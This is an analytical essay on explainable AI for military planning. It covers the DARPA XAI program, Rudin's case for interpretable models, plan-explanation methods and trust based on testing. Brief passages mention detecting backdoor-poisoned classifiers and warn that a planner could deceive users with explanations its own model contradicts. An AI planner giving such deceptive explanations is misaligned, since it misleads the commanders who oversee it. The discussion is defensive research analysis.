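DARPA intended to give the teams a set of common problems in the second phase. In their 2021 retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues report that it soon seemed more valuable to explore a variety of approaches across many kinds of problem. The teams therefore continued on different tasks. The program gained breadth but lost the direct comparison that the second phase was supposed to provide. If one team's explanations help people play a strategy game and another's help them predict a medical classifier's output, the two results don't show which method is better.

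The Naval Research Laboratory instead developed an explanation scoring system, which graded the design of each team's user study. It covered the choice of task and users, the hypothesis, the explanations and their interface, and how the researchers collected and analyzed their data. A high score meant that a study could be trusted to answer its question, so a well-designed study could earn one even if it found that the explanations made no difference.

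DARPA also dropped its plan for a computational model of explanation. IHMC was supposed to turn psychological theories into software that could predict how effective an explanation would be, and then check the predictions against the teams' results. Gunning and colleagues say this proved "a bridge too far". IHMC instead produced descriptive models and the *DARPA XAI Literature Review* (2019), a survey of theories, concepts and evaluation methods with a bibliography about 60 pages long. Without a predictive model, developers, including those building planning tools for military staffs, have to try an explanation on a particular group of users to find out whether it helps them.

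### Two studies of the same method

Two user studies by Charles River's team show how much the results could depend on the design. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) describes one in which 18 participants watched agents play Amidar. The researchers gave one group an interface that indicated how far to trust an agent, and the other group only the game. Because the agents were so brittle, they did not try to explain individual moves.

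The interface plotted two numbers. The first was the gap between the reward the agent expected and the reward it went on to receive, added up from the current moment to the end of the game. The second measured how unfamiliar the situation was:

D(s) = min ‖F(s\*) − F(s)‖²

Here s is the current situation, and F(s) is the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer computes for it. The software compared this list with the list for every situation s\* in the training data and reported the smallest squared distance, D. A small D meant that the network processed the situation much like one in the training data. The interface also showed how well the agent would do if someone changed the board, with a green border if it would keep more than 75% of its usual score and a red one otherwise.

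On a five-point scale, participants with the interface rated their acceptance of the system at 4.02, compared with 2.67 for those without it, a statistically significant difference. Their trust was also higher, at 3.32 against 2.6, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.058), although the paper's abstract says it was. Participants did not become clearly better at predicting how the agents would perform. The interface made people more willing to accept an agent, but the study did not show that they understood it better, which is worrying if the agent is brittle.

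A staff could use something like the familiarity measure with a planner built on a neural network, since the software can compute it before anyone approves the plan. The first number would be less useful because the software had to play the game to the end to calculate it, and a commander cannot do that with a real operation.

The team's final study, which Druce and colleagues describe in *Brittle AI*, gave participants a reason to understand the agent. They played a small scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II and could choose when to hand some of their troops to an AI helper. The researchers had built faults into the helpers that made them fail in about a third of the attacks. One helper would stop shooting and walk towards the enemy if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

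After using CAMEL's explanations, participants understood the helpers better and got better results with them. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations. Participants learned when to leave the helper off, and some positioned their own troops to draw enemies away from the area that triggered the fault, both of which are close to what DARPA meant by managing an AI partner.

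But the conditions were favorable. The faults were short rules about things the players could see, whereas an agent like the one in Amidar may fail in ways no short rule describes. The experimenters also guided participants through the interface and had them read explanations aloud. An earlier StarCraft scenario had been too complex for people without a background in AI to learn about the agent in the hour or so available.

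Some participants understood correct explanations but rejected them because they could not believe that the helper would fail in a way no human would. Others dismissed the helper as terrible after a few failures, or said that it was "scared of the big enemies". Officers used to judging human subordinates might well make similar mistakes about a planning system.

### What 12,700 participants can and cannot show

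About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or over video calls. The other 10,800 worked on their own, many presumably through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks that DARPA had planned to use. This was a serious effort for the field. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* describes a search of more than 18,000 papers for evidence that researchers had tested claims of human explainability on people.

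Turek's slides list the program's overall conclusions. The only report cited beneath the list is a first-phase evaluation dated 16 May 2019, by two researchers from Knexus Research and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory. DARPA held two of its three major evaluations after that phase, and the slides do not match each conclusion to a study. The total of 12,700 participants is therefore not the sample for any one conclusion.

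According to Turek, users prefer systems that explain their decisions over systems that don't. Although this was the finding most favorable to DARPA's premise, it was the least informative, because people may prefer an explanation that doesn't improve their judgment. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for users to need the help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially useful in unusual cases. But the effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse.

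Campaign planning is difficult and often involves unusual situations, so some of these findings favor explaining plans. The finding about mental effort counts against it, because an explanation of a long plan would take more effort to absorb than an explanation of a label on a picture. A commander also doesn't know in advance which plans are wrong, and so has to read the explanation every time. Turek notes that measurements can change over time. A staff would use a planner for months, so its trust in the planner after one session might be a poor guide to its trust later.

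The slides also report that users trust a system significantly more if it can take their advice as well as explain itself. UC Berkeley's team worked on self-driving software that accepted written rules as advice, and reported that the advice improved both trust and safety. The safety gain matters more, because greater trust is desirable only if the system deserves it.

All of this evidence comes from tasks much smaller than a campaign. Even the autonomy problem concerned test operators and learned policies in simulators. A chart in Turek's slides includes commanders among the possible users, but nobody in the program tested a commander judging a campaign plan. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), an outside survey written while the program was still running, found that the program focused largely on the reasons for specific decisions and on post-hoc methods for deep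 learning. Explanations of single decisions may not reveal how the choices in a plan depend on each other.

### What the armed forces received

The program mainly delivered software. On its program page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA promised a library of modules that others could refine for defense or commercial use. The result was the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), a public website with a searchable collection of the teams' work and a common software framework. Kitware, a company that had worked on UC Berkeley's team, built the first version in a one-year follow-on project.

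The framework specializes in saliency maps, which *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues) describes as showing which input features an algorithm attended to. One way to make such a map is to cover a small part of an image, run the classifier again and record how much its score falls. The software repeats this across the whole image and colors the areas that made the most difference when covered. If a classifier of military vehicles depends on the road behind them, the map may show this. The method can also mark the parts of a screen that influenced a game-playing agent, but it has no obvious way to show why one phase of an operation should come before another.

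The toolkit is intended for data scientists and developers, whereas DARPA designed the program for analysts and operators. Some of the program's other successes also served specialists. Carnegie Mellon's team built a tool for finding poisoned classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give wrong answers whenever a hidden trigger appears in the image. According to Turek, as of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors alone. A defense department has good reason to want such a tool, but would use it before a system reached a commander.

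Evidence of military adoption comes mostly from Kitware, which has a commercial interest in it. The company reported talks with the Pentagon's Joint AI Center about using the saliency software to test and validate AI. In May 2022, the Pentagon's office for operational testing published a synopsis of the program, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), which shows interest but not use. The strongest evidence is a $2.2 million contract that Kitware (2024) announced in November 2024, to continue work on XAITK and a second toolkit for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. Under that program, the Pentagon's chief AI office develops tools for testing AI across the department.

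Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) describes both toolkits as essential components of that program but says they are so far limited to computer vision. The second toolkit alters images to imitate changes in real sensors and conditions, then measures how well a model performs on them. Kitware was exploring whether saliency maps could help explain the failures these tests expose. The goals of the new contract still included moving the tools into more operational settings and getting more of the department to use them.

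## The case for planners whose reasoning can be read

Most teams in the XAI program began with a system that people could not read and then looked for a way to explain it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should instead build a model that people can read when a decision can do serious harm.

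### Rudin's argument

By a black box, Rudin means a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. The argument against explaining one goes as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is usually a second model that imitates most of its behavior.
2. The imitation cannot match the black box everywhere. If it did, developers could discard the black box and use the imitation.
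3. Some explanations are therefore wrong, and users can't tell which ones.
4. A person making a high-stakes decision needs to know whether the explanation in front of them is right.
5. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.
6. For most high-stakes problems, developers who make the effort can build an interpretable model that is as accurate as a black box.
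7. Developers should therefore use interpretable models for such decisions.

An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time gives a different answer in one case out of ten. Even an imitation that always agrees may reach its answers from different facts. Rudin's example is COMPAS, proprietary software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could rely on race even if COMPAS did not. Likewise, the surrogate in the truck example cited weight for a choice that depended on the hour.

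The claim that a perfect explanation would replace the black box holds for a surrogate, which imitates the whole model. An explanation of one decision can be much smaller. When Johnson's Debrief deleted a fact and the simulated pilot chose differently, the result was true of the original program but could not have replaced it in flying the aircraft. Rudin considers explanations of this sort, such as telling a loan applicant that $1,000 less debt would have changed the answer, and replies that they generally do not suffice for high-stakes decisions, partly because they don't help people combine the model's output with facts outside its database. That is a reasonable objection that such explanations are incomplete, but it doesn't show that they are false, so Rudin's argument is strongest against surrogates.

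Much also depends on whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with three rules that a computer learned from data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. The two models were about equally accurate on records from Broward County, Florida. Rudin also criticizes DARPA for drawing a chart without data or units in its 2016 call for proposals. The chart depicts more accurate kinds of model as harder to explain. But Rudin's examples mostly concern predictions about one person or one piece of equipment, so they do not establish that a readable planner can match an unreadable one. A later section considers that question.

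Rudin suggests two rules for governments. One would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs as well. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. A defense department could apply the milder rule to planning software by requiring vendors of black-box planners to run a search planner on the same exercises and report the results.

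### From predictions to plans

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) responded to the launch of the XAI program in *Explainable Planning* by pointing out that planners which search an explicit model already have a readable basis for explanations. The model describes what each action requires and what it changes, and the planner works out how to combine the actions. A logistics officer could therefore check the model without understanding the search. Fox and colleagues also warned against simply retelling the search in English, because an answer like "Because it got me closer to the goal" is true of almost any step and doesn't tell users what they want to know.

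*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) gives two reasons a plan can puzzle a user. The user may accept the planner's model but be unable to work out all its consequences, or may have a different model of the task. Researchers have developed causal and contrastive explanations mainly for the first problem, and model reconciliation for the second.

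An example with a supply column shows how all three methods work. The column has to take supplies from a depot to an outpost across a river. This is the planner's list of actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Column at depot | Supplies on trucks | 1 |
| Seal engines | Column at depot | Engines sealed | 1 |
| Repair bridge | Engineers at depot | Bridge standing | 5 |
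| Cross by bridge | Column at depot; bridge standing | Column at outpost, no longer at depot | 6 |
| Cross by ford | Column at depot; engines sealed; ford shallow | Column at outpost, no longer at depot | 9 |
| Unload | Column at outpost; supplies on trucks | Supplies at outpost | 1 |

At the start, the column and the engineers are at the depot, the ford is shallow and the bridge is down. The actions happen one after another, so a plan's total time is the sum of the hours each action takes. The planner chooses a plan in which the column loads, seals the engines, crosses by the ford and unloads, which takes 1 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 12 hours. The commander, who believes the bridge is standing, expected the column to load, drive across and unload in 8 hours.

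### Why each step is in the plan

A causal explanation traces how one step makes a later one possible. If the commander asks why the crew should spend an hour sealing engines, the software takes the effect of that action, "engines sealed", and finds that a later step, the ford crossing, requires it. The crossing puts the column at the outpost, where it must be to unload, and unloading achieves the goal. The preconditions also explain the order of the steps. The crew must load before crossing because the crossing takes the column away from the depot.

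In a long plan, these links can be hard to see. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did so because demand at the evening peak would be too high for the network to change its configuration. An engineer who looked only at the afternoon would have seen no reason for the step.

Software can also monitor a plan's preconditions while people carry it out. Fox and colleagues describe ROSPlan, which collects the fixed facts a plan relies on and sends a notification if one changes. For the supply column, it would monitor the depth of the ford, so the staff would hear about a flood before the trucks reached the water. But it would not monitor the bridge, because the chosen plan doesn't use it. If another unit rebuilt the bridge before the column started, the staff would get no alert that the column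 could save four hours. Causal links explain why a plan works, but they don't explain why it is better than the alternative, which the commander also wants to know.

### Why not the bridge?

To answer that question, the software can make the planner try the commander's idea. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, write the planner's model as Π and the user's alternative as a constraint, φ. Here φ is "the plan must include crossing by the bridge". Combining them gives a hypothetical model, Π × φ, and any plan for it is also a plan for Π that satisfies φ. The procedure has four steps:

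1. Turn the commander's question into the constraint φ.
2. Add φ to the model and run the same planner again.
3. Check the new plan against the original model.
4. Show the two plans and their costs side by side.

The fastest plan that uses the bridge is to load, repair the bridge, cross it and unload, which takes 1 + 5 + 6 + 1 = 13 hours, an hour longer than using the ford. The commander can also see from the repair step that the bridge is down, although the software had no information about what the commander believed. If the commander then asks why the column can't cross without a repair, the software forbids the repair as well, finds no plan, and can show which precondition fails.

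People seem mostly to ask why a plan does one thing rather than another. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 151 were of this kind. The method can handle all 151, but it requires the user and the planner to share a vocabulary. A commander who asks why the column doesn't use deception will get no answer if nobody has written an action for deception.

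A planner can also satisfy a constraint in a way that misses the user's point. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry. In the original plan, which takes 20.003 units of time, Tom drives away from a shelf where a pallet is waiting. A user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. In the new plan, which takes 23.504 units, Tom lifts the pallet but puts it straight back, and Jerry delivers it later. The user wanted a plan in which Tom lifted the pallet for a purpose, and Cashmore and colleagues doubt that software can guarantee this in advance. A planner that had to include an attack from the north could likewise send one platoon up the road and bring it back, and comparing that plan with the original would make the commander's idea look worse than it was.

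### Correcting the commander's picture

Model reconciliation deals directly with the commander's mistaken beliefs. Instead of comparing plans, the software looks for the facts that the commander needs to hear. Suppose that the commander is out of date on two other points besides the bridge:

| | Planner's model | Commander's model |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Down | Standing |
| Engineers | At depot | Away |
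| Time to repair the bridge | 5 hours | 3 hours |

In their original paper on the method, Chakraborti and colleagues define an explanation as a set of changes to the human's model, each of which brings it into line with the planner's. Call the changed model M̂ and the planner's chosen plan π\*. The explanation is complete if

C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

where C(π\*, M̂) is what the chosen plan costs in the changed model and C\*(M̂) is the cost of the cheapest plan there. In other words, the commander would now agree that no plan is better. The software tries single changes, then pairs and so on, until it finds the smallest set that works.

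For the supply column, the software can tell the commander only that the bridge is down and leave out the other two corrections. The commander thinks the engineers are away, so a repair seems impossible and the ford seems the only way across.

This short explanation can fail when the commander learns something else. If someone mentions that the engineers are at the depot, the commander will calculate that they could repair the bridge in three hours and the column could finish in 1 + 3 + 6 + 1 = 11 hours. The 12-hour plan looks wrong again, even though what the commander learned is true. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second, "monotonic" type of explanation, which remains valid whatever further corrections the commander receives. The shortest one here tells the commander that the bridge is down and that a repair takes five hours. A staff that receives news all day would probably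 do better with this longer version.

The method needs a model of what the commander believes. No headquarters keeps one, so the software would have to estimate it from past exchanges. In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024) account for uncertainty by weighting each statement in the human's model. Their software then looks for facts that make the conclusion more probable in that model while conflicting with it as little as possible. A planner can also avoid the problem by choosing an explicable plan, one close to what the commander expects, though it may perform worse.

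### Faithful to the model

All three methods take their reasons from the model that the planner searched, so they cannot cite a fact missing from it. A separate program can also step through the plan and confirm that every precondition holds when the plan needs it. If the planner always finds an optimal plan, the entry for the bridge decided the route, because changing that entry to "standing" would make the planner send the column over the bridge in 8 hours.

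The guarantee is weaker for planners that stop early. Krarup and colleagues note that limits on time and memory commonly lead planners to return an acceptable plan instead of the best one. The choice between two acceptable plans may then depend on which one the search reached first, which the model does not record. A contrastive question cannot explain such a choice, but it can expose it by turning up a better plan. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues caution more generally that using readable symbols hardly makes modern reasoning systems explainable by itself.

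Faithfulness also depends on a rule in model reconciliation that programmers could remove, which is that every correction must match the planner's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, a planner could deceive the user with explanations that its own model contradicts. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book from the same research group, has a chapter on deceiving observers and credits the research offices of the US Navy, Air Force and Army with supporting much of the work. Armed forces have obvious uses for plans that mislead an enemy, but military staff would need to be certain that their own planner was not giving them false explanations.

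### When the model is wrong about the war

An explanation can accurately describe a planner's reasoning even when the planner's model of the world is wrong, as with the mistyped load limit in the truck example. If engineers have repaired the bridge since the planner's last update, "the column is taking the ford because the bridge is down" still gives the planner's reason for the route, but the bridge is no longer down. Conversely, someone might add that the ford is out of range of enemy artillery, which may be true but played no part in the planner's choice.

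Model reconciliation makes this problem worse because it assumes that the planner is right. Vasileiou and colleagues list this among the method's usual assumptions, along with access to the human's model and that nothing happens by chance. The software would try to correct a commander who drove over the bridge this morning, even though the commander has the better information. In the original paper on the method, however, the human can argue back and have the planner's model changed, and military software would need to make that easy.

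Omissions are harder to catch than false entries. If the enemy has mined the ford and nobody has written "ford clear of mines" as a precondition, mines will not appear in any explanation. The commander will read a list of true reasons and will have to notice what is missing.

### When the search is too large to convey

Anyone can check the supply column's alternatives in a minute. But a model with only 40 yes-or-no facts has 2⁴⁰ possible situations, or about a trillion, and a campaign involves far more than 40 facts. The commander can't check a search that large, so they have to trust the planner's claim that there is no better plan.

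The difficulty is greatest when no plan exists. Fox and colleagues call it extremely challenging to turn an exhaustive search into a short, clear argument. Software can produce a formal certificate that a problem has no solution, but Chakraborti and colleagues, in their 2020 survey, describe these certificates as too complicated for end users. They discuss two simpler kinds of answer. Suppose the ford floods and the engineers leave, so the column cannot cross. The software can look for a small change that would make a plan possible, such as bringing the engineers back. Or it can remove details, such as the loading, unloading and sealing of engines, until it is obvious that the column cannot cross the river.

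Finding the smallest explanation can also take too long. In tests on block-stacking problems, the original paper on model reconciliation reports search times of 2 to 19 seconds when the two models differed in three places, and 48 seconds to almost two hours when they differed in ten. Each additional difference doubles the number of combinations the software may have to consider. The smallest explanation can also be long. In a delivery problem with five differences, it included four or five of them. The researchers have ways to speed up the search, but a headquarters' model and its planner's could easily differ on hundreds of facts.

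### When an enemy gets to choose

An enemy, unlike a river, can react to where the column crosses. A staff could add enemy actions to the model, such as "destroy bridge" and "ambush ford", and have the planner prepare a response to each, but the number of cases grows quickly. If the enemy has ten options at each of five points, the planner must consider 100,000 sequences, and the commander can't read explanations for all of them.

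To narrow the list, someone has to estimate what the enemy will do. A readable model may mislead here, because "the enemy will not attack at night" looks just like "the bridge is down" once both are lines in a file, even though the first is a guess about an opponent who wants it to be wrong. A planner could label each entry as an observation or an estimate, which would help the commander know which ones to question but wouldn't make the estimates more accurate.

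Readable rules could also help an enemy who obtained them. If the planner prefers shallow fords, for example, the enemy could wait at one. Rudin doubts that secrecy is a good defense in civilian settings, since a well-designed credit score should encourage people to improve their finances, but this reasoning does not apply to war. The model must therefore be open to the staff and secret from everyone else, which is a familiar requirement for military plans.

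### Fuel, timing and plain English

The supply column's model treats most facts as true or false, but real operations also depend on quantities that change continuously, such as fuel and water levels. Systems that combine the two are called hybrid systems. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends contrastive explanation and model reconciliation to them. Planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. When a planner returns no plan, the user cannot tell whether the task is impossible or the planner failed to find a solution.

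One method in Sarwar's thesis can prove that no plan exists within set bounds. Another identifies waypoints that any solution would have to pass and checks whether the system can reach them. For a supply column, this might show that the trucks run out of fuel before the far bank, which is more useful to a commander than "no plan found". Sarwar's test problems include a car, a generator and a planetary lander, so they are closer to engineering problems than to military planning.

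Someone also has to translate commanders' English orders into the planning model. If a language model does this, it may leave out a condition. Suppose the order says to use the bridge only after the engineers have certified it, but the language model writes only "bridge standing" as the precondition. The planner may then send the column over an uncertified bridge. Its explanation, that the bridge is standing, would match the planning model but wouldn't reveal that the plan violates the order. An officer would have to compare the preconditions with the original order to find the mistake.

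Language models could also translate the commander's questions into formal constraints. In 2019, Cashmore and colleagues considered this a significant research challenge, and their users had to select from a list of formal questions. The translation matters because a question like "Why not the bridge?" can have more than one meaning. If the software takes it to mean any plan that includes the bridge, the answer is 13 hours. If it takes it to mean crossing without a repair, no plan exists. Displaying the constraint next to the answer would let the commander check which question the planner had solved.

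### DARPA's later programs

DARPA has since funded attempts to combine learning with logic. In its call for the Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning program (ANSR), DARPA (2022) wrote that machine learning lacks transparency, while symbolic reasoning can be assured but copes badly with real-world uncertainty. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced that the agency had selected teams. The program manager, Alvaro Velasquez, informally defined trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform an underspecified task. A good test record could provide that confidence without any explanation. According to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), ANSR's budget rose from $9.6 million in fiscal 2023 to $19 million in 2025, then fell to $4 million in 2026, probably because the program was nearly complete.

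A newer program, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), again makes explanation a goal. DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) criticizes the usual industry practice of tacking reasoning components onto a language model, which it says gives only weak assurance. That criticism might well apply to a language model that translates orders for a separate planner. CLARA's teams are to build logic into the learning system itself. DARPA (2026) set 16 June as the target date for awards and 22 June for the start of work.

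The program's manager, Benjamin Grosof, presented its requirements to potential bidders in February. His slides, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), define assurance as verifiability with strong explainability and list logistics, wargaming and courses of action among the possible uses. The software must prove its answers automatically, with an error rate no higher than that of the best existing systems. Users should be able to expand the proof level by level, and each item may expand into no more than ten others. This limit keeps each expansion readable, but a proof six levels deep could still have a million items at the bottom. None of the metrics in the slides measures whether users understand the proof, which was the main thing DARPA wanted to measure in the XAI program.

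Grosof acknowledges that logic-based systems apply to a narrow range of problems and slow down as the logic becomes more expressive. The slides' example of logic that users can follow is a pilot project for checking compliance with a US banking regulation, a field where officials have already written down the rules. For uncertain facts, the slides show that the number of probabilities needed depends on how the facts are related. A full table of probabilities for 600 true-or-false statements would need 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, more than any computer could store. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 entries are enough. The facts in a military campaign may not fall into independent groups, since an enemy who has destroyed a bridge is probably also watching the ford.

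## The case for trusting tests rather than explanations

A commander who cannot check a planner's whole search has to trust some of its work, however readable its model is. Some critics of explainable AI conclude that this trust should be based on the planner's record. They argue that users need evidence of how often a system succeeds and where it fails, and that users can often get this evidence without an explanation of the system's decisions.

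### Medicines that nobody could explain

The argument comes from medical ethics. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century and are still unsure why it helps. If doctors had withheld these drugs until someone understood how they worked, patients would have suffered needlessly.

Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements developed cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison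 group.

Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they understand nearly all the causes involved. Medical knowledge has far more gaps, so a good trial deserves more weight than a good theory. In a military plan, load limits and travel times are engineering questions, but forecasts of enemy behavior rest on even weaker theory than most of medicine. The argument for trusting tests over explanations is therefore most persuasive for the parts of a plan where any explanation would depend on guesswork.

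In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as low risk, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. The researchers preferred a less accurate model they could read and correct. Defenders of testing reply that the network was right about who would die under normal care, and would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who needed intensive care. They would approve each system for one specified decision, based on trials with real patients, and keep auditing it. This works only if somebody notices that predicting who will die under normal care is different from deciding who needs intensive care.

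*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. By that standard, a black-box planner might be acceptable if it only proposed courses of action and the commander really made the decision.

### The military version

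Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, makes a similar case about weapons. An anti-radiation missile homes in on enemy radar signals. Its crew needs to know when it will work and when it won't, and they can learn this in training without becoming engineers. Wood extends the argument to AI that nobody fully understands, comparing it to animals in combat roles. A dog's handler, for example, can learn to predict what the dog will do without being able to explain why.

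One worry is that such systems will meet situations nobody foresaw. Operators who send a drone to map a tunnel network cannot know exactly what it will do, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Wood answers that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels. Operators need to predict how the drone will respond to a particular obstacle, and Wood thinks they will learn more about this from practice with the machine than from its explanations.

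Explanations also have drawbacks in combat. Nobody is there to read them if a weapon operates without supervision. When someone is supervising, a short explanation may omit the factors that mattered, and a full one may take too long to read. Wood also fears that commanders will assume anyone can operate a machine that explains itself, and will neglect training with that particular machine. But Wood values explanations for designers and for people investigating a failure.

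Some of this applies poorly to campaign planning, where a staff usually has hours rather than seconds and the commander reads the plan before anyone moves. The point about training applies better, since officers who have used the same planner in many exercises will know things about it that its explanations leave out. Wood offers no experiments, so the risk of overconfidence remains a hypothesis here.

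### What a commander would get instead

A test record is the most basic substitute for an explanation. If a planner fails with probability p, its chance of succeeding in all of n independent exercises is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does succeed in all of them, testers can be 95% confident that p is below roughly 3/n, the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. A perfect record in 100 exercises supports a failure rate below about 3%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 exercises without a failure, and all of them would have to resemble the operations the planner will be used for.

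A planner could also come with stated limits of use, like the approved uses on a drug's label. In the truck example, the policy had been trained only on heavy trucks by day and light trucks at night. A label restricting it to those cases would have kept heavy trucks off the bridge, even if nobody had discovered that the policy was responding to the hour. But whoever wrote the label would have had to think of recording departure times, because a limit such as "trucks of 5 to 30 tons" would not have kept heavy trucks off the bridge.

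In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) blames some civilian deaths on people trusting automated tools beyond their validated reliability. One example is the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, which Mackiewicz attributes to wrong coordinates, so the examples concern automation in general as well as AI.

With calibrated confidence, the commander would know how much to rely on a particular forecast. A planner is calibrated if, among all the plans it rates at 80%, about 80% succeed. Conformal prediction can produce a similar guarantee from past errors. Suppose a staff has recorded how many hours later than forecast the column arrived on each of 99 supply runs. To get a 90% guarantee, the staff sorts the delays from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that delay is 3 hours and the next forecast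 is 12, the staff can say that the column will arrive within 15 hours. Statements made this way will be right at least 90% of the time on average.

The method doesn't require looking inside the planner, so it works as well for a neural network as for a search planner. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang et al., 2026) extends a related method to generative models, including a guarantee that the output of AI agents is correct. But the supply-run calculation assumes that the next run comes from the same mix of conditions as the previous 99. If the enemy has just started ambushing columns, the 15-hour figure is no longer reliable.

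Finally, the staff can simulate each proposed plan many times, varying the weather, breakdowns and enemy actions. Unlike the other substitutes, this provides evidence about the specific plan the commander is considering rather than about plans in general.

### Machines that report their own limits

DARPA began funding work of this kind before the XAI program ended. In January 2019 it announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a program to build systems that continuously assess their own performance (DARPA, 2019). Field (2019) reported that the program manager, Jiangying Zhou, wanted a machine that could report "I do well in these conditions". Such a report would answer the questions about success, failure and trust on the XAI program's chart, but not "Why did you do that?" DARPA's *CAML* page lists mission planning among the uses, since operators would know which machines suited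 a task and how much autonomy to give them.

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes such a monitor, built by a team at BAE Systems for a simulated self-driving car. The car used a neural network to estimate the distance to obstacles. The researchers generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow and dusk, and trained the network on half of them. The monitor learned which conditions affected the network's performance and identified more than 95% of them. Its performance forecasts scored 80% when it summarized the conditions briefly and 99% when it used all the available detail, so a commander who wants a one-line warning might get a less accurate one. The researchers also put the bad weather into the simulator themselves, and the monitor would not have learned about an enemy's new deception.

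An experiment at the University of Colorado and the University of North Carolina suggests that people can benefit from a confidence report that contains no reasons. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. They could steer it or let it follow its own policy. Before each task, the robot's software ran the policy 100 times in simulation, compared the good outcomes with the bad ones, and rated its confidence from "very bad" to "very good".

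Each participant did some tasks with a confidence rating and some without. With ratings, participants lost the robot in craters significantly less often, but they gave up on more tasks, and their stated trust in the robot did not rise significantly. They tended to steer when the rating was low and hand over control when it was high, which is close to appropriate trust. But other participants, who received random ratings, tended to follow them too. A confidence rating can therefore mislead people as easily as a false explanation can, and it gives them less to check. The experiment did not compare ratings with explanations, so it doesn't show which helps more.

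A single rating can also hide the source of a problem. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide a planner's confidence into five factors: the expected outcome, the quality of the search, the accuracy of the model, the fit with the user's intentions, and past experience. They have worked out detailed methods for the first two. In their tests, a simulated delivery truck had to evade a pursuer on a road network. Planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead did about equally well on a small network, but on a larger one, those that looked 7 or 10 steps ahead did much worse than one that looked 25 ahead. A good record on small operations may similarly be weak evidence that a planner can handle a campaign.

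### In the Moment

Ordinary tests need a right answer, so if two experienced medics disagree about which casualty to treat first, a tester can't mark the machine's choice wrong. Matt Turek, who managed the XAI program at its end, took up this problem in the second half of the July 2021 slides summarizing the program's results.

Turek borrowed a solution from medical imaging. Radiologists who outline the same tumor draw slightly different boundaries, so researchers compare the software's outline with the range of human ones. Turek proposed a similar comparison for decisions. Researchers would give people and software the same scenarios, describe each decision-maker by a set of attributes, and compute how closely the software matched the people. In the illustration on the slides, one decision-maker has an alignment score of 0.83 and another 0.1.

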